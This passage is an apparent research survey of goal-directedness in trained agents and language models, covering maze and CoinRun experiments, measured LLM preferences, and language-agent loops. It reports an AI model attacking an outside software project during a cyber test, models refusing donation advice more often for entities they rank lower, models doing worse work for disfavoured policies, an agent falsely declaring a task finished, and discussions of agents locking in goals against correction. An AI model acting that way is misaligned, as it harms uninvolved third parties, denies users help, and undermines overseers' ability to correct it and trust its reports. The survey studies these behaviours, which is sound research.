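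Watching the agent during training wouldn't have revealed the problem, because when the cheese is always in the corner, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" predict the same moves. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed can search a set of utility functions for the one that best predicts behaviour, but it couldn't have distinguished these two goals using the training behaviour alone.

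CoinRun also provided a test of whether a learned score controlled the agent's behavior. The network's two outputs were an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward would follow. Training used the critic's estimate to adjust the actor. The critic gave much higher estimates at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

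Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there. The actor carried on through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic had shaped the actor during training, but afterwards the actor's substitute determined what the agent did.

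### Eleven signals for the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks. They always placed the cheese in the corner square for the first network, somewhere in a 2×2 region for the second, and so on up to 15×15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied the network trained with a 5×5 region. The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner supervised that project.

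This mouse sometimes went to cheese outside its training region. The researchers ran it in more than 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese branched off from the route to the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It did so more often when the cheese was near the corner or near the fork. Using three such distances, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese.

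One of those distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese. This is odd because the mouse can't walk through walls, so the best policy would depend only on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues think that being visibly close to the cheese triggers the mouse to pursue it. They conclude that the network has at least two goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

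The researchers then looked inside the network, which has 128 *channels* about halfway through. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly lines up with the maze. In 11 of them, the numbers visibly changed with the position of the cheese. To test whether these 11 channels affected the mouse's choice, the researchers replaced their numbers with ones recorded in a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the fork 40% of the time if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% if it was in the same place. So the channels affected the mouse's choice mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

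The researchers chose a square and changed one number out of 32,768, setting the matching value in channel 55 to 5.5. The mouse often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that led to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways they hadn't found.

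The edit to channel 55 looks more like a change of belief than a change of goal. An expected-utility agent with a fixed desire for cheese would also go to the wrong place if someone changed its belief about where the cheese was.

The same doubt applies to another edit. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's signals with and without cheese in the maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the signals, the mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese. In many mazes, the effect was the same as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese.

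A "top-right vector" is better evidence of a second goal. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the top-right corner, and the researchers could add it and subtract the cheese vector at the same time to get both effects. But they made the vector by comparing the maze with a version in which the mouse could get further into the corner, so adding it may also have changed the network's representation of the maze. The experiments show that what the mouse pursues depends on several signals that people can edit, but they don't cleanly separate the network's goals from its beliefs.

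### Plans inside trained agents

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is *model-free*, meaning that its designers, unlike MuZero's, didn't include an explicit model of the game for it to plan with.

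The researchers trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read two things from the network's signals for each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait for five steps at the start.

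They then edited the plans. In 200 levels, the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and in another 200 it could push a box along a short or a long path. They removed the short path from the plan and added the first step of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the player solved the puzzle by the long path.

| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
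| Send the player the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with a random edit | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Send a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with a random edit | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plan therefore controls the route, and the network can still solve the puzzle after someone changes the plan. This is close to the division between instrumental and final goals, and it developed without anyone designing it. But the goal in every level was to put boxes on targets, so the experiment can't show whether the network had learned that goal or another one that coincided with it.

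Language models are harder to edit. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in grids written as text. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal signals, and this map placed the goal within about two squares of its true position on average. Averaged across test conditions, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were correct according to this map. Someone who saw only the moves might conclude that the model wasn't trying to reach the goal, when it was often following an inaccurate map.

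The model also moved towards keys that had no use. When the researchers added a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this competed with the goal in its instructions. If so, an agent's behaviour depends on habits from training as well as on the final goal stated in its prompt.

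Altering the model's signals in a single layer did not redirect it. Only changing every layer at once affected its moves. These tests were preliminary, but they suggest that goals in larger models may not be as easy to edit as the mouse's.

### Whether a capable agent needs a wrapper

In 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist asked why so many people expect an advanced AI to have one fixed final goal, outside and above everything else it does. He called this structure a *wrapper*. A decision-theory core is a wrapper if nothing else in the system can change its utilities.

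People manage without a fixed goal. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty. A "wrapper-mind" would have all the abilities of the thirty-year-old but use them to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. nostalgebraist thought it mattered a great deal whether AI would be a wrapper-mind, because an AI that wasn't one might be open to persuasion. He accepted that an agent with a fixed goal will protect it, but pointed out that this doesn't explain how the agent came to have that goal.

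One reply was that agents with changing goals have a reason to stop them changing. Suppose Alice becomes a werewolf at every full moon, and the werewolf wants different things. Human Alice would do well to chain the werewolf up or look for a cure. The two might instead agree on a compromise and become one agent that pursues it, so that they stop undoing each other's work. On this view, a capable agent will eventually make its goals permanent, even if training gives it a jumble of them.

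The mouse is poor evidence against this reply. Alice knows about the full moon and can buy a chain, but the maze network can't alter itself, and nothing in the experiments suggests it anticipates what it will pursue in the next maze. The network may also have less to gain from merging its goals. Another participant in the discussion suggested that there is little pressure for goals to merge when they apply in separate situations. And as with money pumps, an agent can fix a harmful conflict between its goals without adopting a single utility function.

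*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a forum post, argues that training itself favours wrappers. The post accepts that simple rules are often faster than reasoning from a goal and work well in a narrow environment. But if the environments are varied enough, any substitute for what the training rewards (R) will fail in one of them, and training will correct the agent. Only an agent that pursues R itself will need no further correction. Some environments will also be short of resources, so an agent will lose reward if it spends them on other goals. Training should then remove those goals, leaving an agent that pursues R at the expense of everything else.

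CoinRun supports the first part of this argument, since a little variety pushed the agent towards coins, but the mazes support it less well. Mini and colleagues checked the 13 networks trained with regions from 3×3 to 15×15. In all of them, the mouse was less likely to go for the cheese the further the cheese was from the top right-hand corner, when the other two distances were the same. A 15×15 region covers over a third of the full 25×25 grid, so the corner still affected the mouse's choices even when the cheese's position had varied a good deal in training.

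A defender can say that the mazes still weren't varied enough. A critic who answered the post had anticipated this defense and objected that the claim becomes true by definition and predicts nothing if every agent that fails to pursue R is said to have had too little variety in training.

The critic also objected that the post didn't separate how an agent's motivation is organised from what it is directed at. An agent with a wrapper around some goal other than R could pursue R until training ended, like the AI Sotala imagined that behaves well until testing is over. It would earn as much reward as an agent that wanted R for its own sake, so training couldn't select between them.

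The post's author then fell back on a narrower argument. In a varied enough world, an agent can't store a rule for every situation, so it needs something that generates new rules, and training will push this generator towards R. But the author was no longer sure that the generator would be a wrapper, and thought it might emerge from many competing motives. The critic didn't see why an agent couldn't use such a generator as a temporary tool and then go back to what it was doing.

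The Sokoban network has something like a generator. It made plans for levels unlike those in its training, such as ones with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. This shows that training can produce flexible planning without anyone building in a core. But Sokoban has only one goal, so the result doesn't settle whether the planner serves one fixed goal or could serve several.

### A utility function learned from examples

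The AI safety company Conjecture argued in a post that a fixed utility function would be nearly impossible to write. Suppose you want an agent to maximise the number of paperclips. If its utility function counts the paperclips in its camera images, the agent loses points whenever it looks away to make more. If the function counts them in the agent's internal model of the world, you have to locate the paperclips in that model, which is the same problem as finding parcels in AIXI's programs, and the function may stop working when the agent learns a better model.

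The post concludes that an advanced AI will have to learn its utility function from examples, much as it learns its other concepts. Developers could then correct the function with more examples, and it might improve as the rest of the system did.

But a planner would seek out the function's mistakes, as in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example. According to the post, the resulting actions would probably be incoherent, which would limit how much damage the agent could do. A commenter objected that the best actions according to a broken utility function are just as coherent as any others. For example, the function might come to depend only on sensor readings, and an agent could maximise it very competently.

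The CoinRun critic is evidence for the commenter's view. It had learned from experience to estimate reward, and its mistake was systematic, since it gave its highest estimates beside the wall whether or not there was a coin. A planner that maximised this estimate would have gone to the wall and stayed there, which is useless but coherent. However, this is one simple game, and the critic is only a rough stand-in for a learned utility function because it predicts reward rather than defining the agent's goal.

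Learning a utility function also doesn't remove the wrapper. If learning stops and a planner maximises the learned function from then on, the agent has a fixed goal again. If learning continues, the agent may have reason to interfere with the examples it learns from, since they will change what it pursues.

### Goals that change as an agent learns and reflects

The maze experiments don't show a goal changing over time. The researchers tested the network after they had finished training it, and the mouse went for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others because the mazes were different. A system can lack a wrapper either by having several goals or by revising them.

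Herd and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an agent's effective goals can change:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent comes to value different things | A person switches political party |
| It interprets an old goal differently | Someone decides that cows count as pets and should have the same protection |
| It edits its own motivation | Someone accepts an implant that gives them constant ecstasy |
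| It edits its picture of the world | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of looking after real ones |

An agent accepts the implant if it adds up all the reward it expects to receive, because the implant provides an enormous amount. It refuses if it judges the outcome by its present goals, just as the delivery robot declined an update to its utilities. Because full prediction takes a lot of computation, Herd and colleagues suggest a mixed design in which the agent uses learned associations to choose what to think about, then makes a full prediction before it acts, especially if the action would change its own motivation.

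The edit to channel 55 is a crude example of the case in the last row of the table. People changed the network's internal representation of the maze, and the mouse went after cheese that wasn't there. An agent that could edit its own representations this way might do so for the same reason that AIXI takes over its reward signal.

*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (Herd, 2025) applies the question to language models that can work for a long time. Herd imagines an agent that is sorting product reviews and reasons about why it is doing so. It is sorting them to evaluate the product, which a user asked it to do. If it then considers why it does what users ask, it may find no clear answer. It might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, that its goal is to be as helpful as its developers intended, or that preventing harm matters most and requires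 forcing people to be safe.

Herd worries that reflection can lead an agent to consider unfamiliar situations before anything in the world has changed. An agent might ask how its goals would apply if it ran the world, which is far from anything in its training. The answer could reveal a misgeneralised goal, as moving the cheese did.

Reflection could also make goals more stable. An agent with several open-ended goals may realise that they compete for its time, and that a later version of itself could neglect the ones it now considers most important. It would then have reason to rank them and protect the ranking, as Alice does. Herd once hoped that this would preserve the goals developers had given an AI. He now thinks this is unlikely by default, because an agent about to fix its priorities has good reason to examine them first, and may change them as a result.

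In September 2025, Herd could find no experiments that directly tested what happens when language models reason about their goals. In his own test session, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. This shows that a model can produce the argument for locking in goals, but it's weak evidence that a model would act on that argument, because models learn from a lot of text in which people make it.

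*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* accepts that language models have no hidden planner with aims of its own, but concludes that they therefore lack something general intelligence requires. This is a fair objection to treating the mouse as a preview of superintelligence. But the argument makes the prediction hard to refute, because it counts every capable system without a wrapper as not yet general. It becomes less convincing as such systems become more capable.

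A better test would need an agent that has several learned goals, can foresee when they will conflict, and can edit itself. If the agent understood that its goals would conflict and that it could change them, but still left them alone, nostalgebraist would have much stronger evidence than a mouse sometimes going to a corner instead of the cheese.

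## Language models' measured preferences and what the models do

Researchers had to infer the maze-solving mouse's goals from its moves and internal signals. They can also ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers. Recent models answer thousands of these questions consistently enough for researchers to fit a utility function to their answers. This looks like evidence of an expected-utility core that nobody designed. In 2026, several groups tested whether these preferences predict what the models do in other situations.

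If an expected-utility core with these utilities controlled the model, the core would use them for every decision, and the model would work harder for outcomes it ranked highly. On the goal-management view, the ranking looks more like a list of desires in Bratman's sense, which affect the model's work only once some process has turned them into goals.

### Fitting a utility function to answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, since the order can affect the answer.

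Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers treated each outcome's utility as a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution. Outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If both variances are 1, the probability is 50% when the average utilities are equal, Φ(1/√2), or about 76%, when x's is 1 higher, and about 92% when x's is 2 higher. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match the model's answers.

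The fit can fail, so it is more informative than utility functions that fit any behaviour. Suppose a model chooses a parrot over a bicycle 76% of the time, and a bicycle over a kettle 76% of the time. With unit variances, the three utilities must be 2, 1 and 0, so the model should choose the parrot over the kettle 92% of the time. If it chooses the parrot only half the time, these utilities do not fit its choices.

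### More consistent answers from larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that the larger ones gave more coherent answers. One measure was how often a model's preferences formed a cycle like the fruit agent's, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

They also tested directly whether the models' preferences fit expected utility. If a model gives $100 a utility of 2 and $0 a utility of 0, a coin flip between them should have a utility of 1. They estimated each gamble's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the expected utility of its outcomes. The difference shrank as models got larger, even when the question gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average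 utility of each candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

This test is stricter than von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Their utilities come from an agent's choices between gambles, whereas the utilities tested here come from how consistently a model chooses between ordinary outcomes. The two methods needn't produce the same scale, so an agent could satisfy all four axioms and still fail this test.

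Larger models also seemed to distinguish means from ends. In 20 short scenarios, each starting situation had a given chance, such as 70% or 20%, of leading to a good result. Larger models' utilities for the starting situations more closely matched their utilities for the likely results. The pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this if someone asked it directly. The researchers derived such ratios by fitting a curve, U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N people from each country. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American ones, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

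Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which the models' preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences, as Omohundro's argument about protecting goals predicts. But the researchers caution that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

Two of their results come closer to showing that the utilities guide decisions. When they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Probes could also recover the utilities from the models' internal signals. But a network can contain a score that doesn't affect its actions, as in CoinRun, where the actor didn't use the critic's estimate.

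*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites these results as evidence that sufficiently advanced models can have "stable internal goal and value structures". That conclusion holds only if the utilities influence more than the models' answers to questions about their preferences.

### Doubts about the questions

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object that when a model is forced to choose between two answers, its choices reflect other influences as well as its preferences. The results are especially hard to interpret when the model picks each option half the time. It may be indifferent, or it may always choose whichever option comes first, which gives 50% when researchers swap the order. It may also have a preferential gap, which researchers could distinguish from indifference by adding a dollar to one option, as in Thornley's example.

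The wording of a question can also strongly affect what models choose. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) gave models a choice that included a premium option. Models chose that option 248% more often when the prompt described the purchase as a special treat than when it described a normal purchase. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised the rate by 36%. Fitted utilities could account for the first result by treating a special treat and an ordinary purchase as different outcomes, but they predict much less if every change of wording creates a new outcome.

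Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models state in general terms with the choices they make in detailed scenarios. Economists draw the same distinction between people's stated and revealed preferences. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that Gu and colleagues found substantial differences between the models' stated principles and their choices. It also reports another group's finding that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers ask about them.

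These criticisms are about whether the answers reveal a stable ranking. Even if they do, the ranking might not affect the model's other behaviour.

### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models their preferred outcomes as prizes. They first measured the preferences of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies.

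They fitted a separate set of utilities for each model and area, and held back 5% of the pairs to test the fit. The utilities predicted the models' choices in these pairs with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. The rankings were mostly sensible. Qwen3.6 Plus gave saving 60 humans a utility of 2.71 and saving one cockroach −2.49, and it preferred saving 60 cockroaches to saving two. But the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe, which their developers presumably didn't intend.

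The models then did four kinds of writing: persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice. The prompt said that the work was part of a competition and that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the work won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other.

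Three other language models judged each pair without being told what was promised in the prompts. They compared the two pieces in both orders, and the majority decided. With seven models, four kinds of writing, four areas and 75 comparisons for each combination, there were 8,400 pairs. More than half were ties, leaving 3,865 with a winner.

The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. No model did reliably better work for its preferred outcomes on any of the four tasks. The promised outcomes differed in utility by 2.18 on average. With unit variances, a model asked to choose between two outcomes that far apart would pick the one with higher utility about 94% of the time.

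This result could mean that the models can't vary the quality of their work, or that the judges can't detect the differences. Zhou and Ackerman therefore changed the prompts in three other ways. They added a plea to try as hard as possible and, separately, told the model that it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled". They also promised harmful outcomes, such as funding for research into ethnically targeted bioweapons, and compared the work with what the model produced when the prompt promised nothing. The table gives the share of decided comparisons won by the first version named in each row.

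| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Plea to try hard against no plea | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

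The plea produced reliably better work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It made incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome made them less than 2 words longer. The judges tended to favour longer pieces, but the plea still improved features such as the depth of an essay's argument after the researchers adjusted for length.

Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations:

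- *The prizes were too similar.* If so, larger utility gaps should have produced more wins. Each extra unit of utility multiplied the odds of winning by an estimated 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14, so there was no reliable trend.
- *The models were already doing their best.* Work for preferred outcomes was no better than work from the prompt without the plea, which the plea easily improved on.
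- *The models had no chance to think about the prize.* Letting them reason before they wrote their essays made no difference.

They also found no reliable effect on coding and mathematics tests, but those results add little evidence because a strong plea for effort didn't improve scores on such tests either, according to Ackerman's post about the experiment, *do llms have desires*.

However, in the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. According to Ackerman's post, this came entirely from the political policies, apparently because models did worse work for policies they ranked very low. They didn't do better work for preferred policies than for an unspecified outcome. The models may therefore respond to a few outcomes they strongly reject, as they did to the bioweapons, without working harder for the ones they prefer.

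Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models, because of the cost. In Mazeika and colleagues' experiments, preferences became more coherent with scale, and the effects of those preferences might grow with scale too.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

Models' measured preferences predict some of their behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to compare 72 entities that someone might donate to. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers were almost identical, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same order.

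This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are very similar questions. The second prompt also described the choice as subjective, and Slama and colleagues note that the models may have taken this as permission to use their own preferences.

More surprisingly, the models often declined to give donation advice, and all five did so more often when the question involved entities that ranked lower in their measured preferences, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences, and a user who met a refusal couldn't easily tell that a preference had made it more likely.

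The researchers then had the models answer reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred. For one, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. A third model showed the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no significant relationship.

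On longer tasks that required tools, such as web research and cybersecurity puzzles, preferences had no significant effect on any model. But Slama and colleagues tested only ten entities on these tasks, so they could have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between advice and performance. Developers train models heavily to be helpful, and that training may outweigh a weak preference when a user needs a correct answer. The preferences may instead be associations learned from text that produce a consistent ranking but don't function as goals. If the first explanation is right, the preferences might show up in situations where the training has less influence. If the second is right, they may matter little, although Slama and colleagues say the preferences' effects could still grow with scale.

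### Separating preferences from mistakes

An agent can also want something and pursue it badly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) introduced a way to estimate a model's preferences together with the errors it makes in acting on them.

Suppose a model manages a fishery and cares equally about today's and tomorrow's catch. It can catch ten fish today and none tomorrow, or six on each day. The second plan is better because it yields twelve fish in total, but the model will take the ten if it plans only one day at a time. Someone who assumed it was a perfect maximiser would wrongly conclude that it didn't care about tomorrow's catch.

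Abels and colleagues' method starts with a utility function that covers the agent's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It then adds five ways in which choices can depart from the best plan:

- The agent may give later results less weight. In the fishery, it takes the ten fish if it values a fish tomorrow at less than two-thirds of a fish today.
- It may look only one step ahead on some decisions.
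- It may choose inconsistently between options of similar value.
- It may tend to repeat its last action.
- It may occasionally choose without regard to value.

The researchers estimated all these quantities from models' choices in three games about shared resources and public goods. They also gave the models 15 standard tests from behavioural economics that measure the same preferences in isolation. Preferences estimated from those tests didn't consistently predict choices in the games, but a description fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others.

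So the models have tendencies that carry over between situations, even if simple questions fail to measure them. This makes Zhou and Ackerman's result weaker evidence that models have no preferences that matter. But the three games resemble one another much more than choosing between outcomes resembles writing an essay. The fit also shows only that the models behave as if the fitted description were true of them.

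### A maximiser that doubts the promise

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities don't motivate the models as desires motivate people. In terms of the delivery-robot test, they changed the utility of the prize, kept the task the same, and saw no change in the work. This suggests that the fitted utilities don't control the models' behavior, at least in writing tasks.

But a prize matters to a maximiser only if it expects the sponsor to deliver. Suppose the promised outcome is worth 100 units of utility to the model, trying hard raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and the effort lowers its utility by 1. If the model is sure the sponsor will deliver, trying hard gains it 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9. If it thinks there is only a 5% chance of that, the gain is 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 − 1 = −0.5, so it doesn't try hard. Whether the prize was 60 humans or one cockroach would then make little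 difference to the model's effort.

A reader of Ackerman's post objected that the model could probably tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did affect the work. Ackerman added that when the models reasoned in writing, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often took the promise at face value.

The second reply is better, though a model may doubt something without writing it down. The first doesn't show that the models believed the promise. Developers train models to avoid helping with bioweapons, so merely mentioning one could make the writing worse even if the model didn't expect anyone to build it.

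The disbelieving maximiser fits these results only if it also dislikes effort. If it didn't mind effort, even a 5% chance of getting the promised outcome would be a reason to do its best, as long as that outcome was better than nothing. It would then write equally well for preferred and dispreferred outcomes, as Zhou and Ackerman observed. But a plea to try harder did improve the work. Both prompts in that comparison promised money for a children's hospital, so a maximiser that cared about sick children and didn't mind effort would have done its best without the plea.

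A language model has no obvious reason to avoid effort, but training may have given it a preference for short answers or for doing no more than a user asks. If so, the plea could work by changing what the user is asking for. The goal-management side would also expect this, because an instruction gives the model a goal, whereas the promise of a prize only mentions something the model ranks highly.

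### A judgement that didn't change the action

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar mismatch in a more serious setting. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

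Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. They edited the summary the model was working from, adding more and more evidence that its target was a real person outside the test. As the evidence grew, the model became more likely to say, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked as often as before when allowed to continue the task. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that doing so would harm real people.

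Adding a section that told Mythos 5 not to attack was much more effective, although the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. As in the writing experiment, the model's behaviour depended more on an explicit instruction than on the judgement it gave when asked.

Here too, part of the explanation could be that the model didn't believe its targets were real. While attacking, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated. A maximiser that believed this would see no harm in attacking. But when somebody asked, Mythos 5 called the person real on the same evidence, so its belief would have to depend on what it was doing. A core with a single model of the world would use the same belief to answer the question and to choose the action.

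Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, different processes may shape what the model says about an attack and whether it carries one out. In many runs, the models attacked without reasoning about real-world harm, so they don't appear to have weighed the harm and found it acceptable.

### How to tell the explanations apart

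A decisive experiment would vary the utility of the prize separately from the model's belief in the promise. It should use tasks where a plea for effort is known to improve the work, such as Zhou and Ackerman's essay tasks.

To make the promise believable, the experimenters could pay for the outcomes and let the model check records of earlier payments. They should also ask it how likely payment is. A method from Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, would help. They ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then work out how bad each kind of error would have to be for that decision to make sense. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 10% chance of an infection and still recommends treatment. That decision makes sense only if missing an infection is at least nine times as bad as treating someone who doesn't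 have one.

The experimenters would then change the utilities inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, but retraining can change many parts of a model at once. It is more precise to edit the internal signals from which probes can read the utilities, as researchers did with the mouse's signals for the cheese. Slama and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) have already changed how models divide money in simple games by editing internal signals.

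The edit should make the model prefer an outcome it used to rank low, and the experimenters can confirm this with forced choices. They would then promise that outcome as a prize and compare the model's essays with those it wrote for the same prize before the edit.

| What explains the original result | When the promise becomes believable | When an edit also raises the prize's utility |
|---|---|---|
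| The model maximises these utilities but doubted the promise | It writes better for preferred outcomes | It writes better for the prize it used to rank low |
| The utilities guide only its answers about preferences | Its writing doesn't change | Its forced choices change, but its writing doesn't |
| Training to be helpful outweighs the utilities | Its writing changes little | Its writing changes little, but changes more in models with less of this training |

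The edit might also change what the model believes, as the edit to channel 55 seems to have done to the mouse, so the experimenters would need to ask the model again how likely payment is. They would also need to try random edits of the same size. If believable promises improved the writing but the edit had no effect, the model would be responding to prizes through a part the probes missed.

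## Language agents: a model inside a control program

In most of the experiments on preferences, a language model answered a question or wrote one piece of text. The most capable AI agents of 2026 put such a model inside an ordinary program, which calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions it outputs. This combination is a *language agent*. Its goal is usually a sentence or two of plain English, so nobody has to write a utility function for it. Mikeda and Goertzel point out that any motivation most conversational agents have is implicit in their prompts or their training. The written goal, the program or the trained model could therefore be in control.

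### One software task

A typical language agent has these parts:

- a trained model, which reads text and writes the next step;
- a loop, which carries out that step, adds the result to the text and calls the model again;
- a stored list of tasks;
- a memory, such as a set of files, for anything that no longer fits in the text;
- tools, such as a search function or a way to run code;
- permission checks on risky actions;
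- rules for when to stop.

Developers can get most of these ready-made. Fan and Lan's review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* describes eight families of software for building agents. LangGraph, for example, can save an agent's state, interrupt the agent and resume it later, while the OpenAI Agents SDK includes approvals, tools and a way to hand work from one agent to another.

Suppose an engineer gives an agent this job: "Customers with a plus sign in their email address can't reset their passwords. Fix this without changing the database." The table shows what happens to this goal at each step of the loop.

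| What happens | What becomes of the goal | What decides this |
|---|---|---|
| The program puts the request at the top of the text it sends to the model | It is written down | The engineer |
| The model lists four tasks: reproduce the fault, find the cause, fix it, run the tests | It is split | The model |
| The model finds that web links treat a plus sign as a space, and changes "fix it" to "encode the address in the link" | A subgoal changes | The model |
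| The text gets too long, so the model summarises it, and the program copies the original request into the new text | It is kept | The program |
| The model wants to tidy up old addresses and asks to edit the database, but the program blocks this | A subgoal is dropped | The permission check |
| The model declares the job finished, but the program runs the tests and one fails | It is kept | The program |
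| The tests pass and the loop ends | It is dropped as achieved | The stopping rule |

Small changes to the program would alter this outcome. If the program kept only the model's summary, the words "without changing the database" might be lost even though no one decided to drop them. If the agent reached a spending limit before the tests passed, the program would abandon the goal, however close the model was to finishing. Like Holtman's legal filter, the permission check blocks an action without weighing its benefits.

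Unlike a BDI agent, this loop has no rule for when to reconsider a plan. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most current agents write a plan before they start using tools, but the model can usually rewrite that plan whenever the program calls it. How firmly the agent sticks to a plan therefore depends on the model's training and the text in its context.

### How long the tasks are

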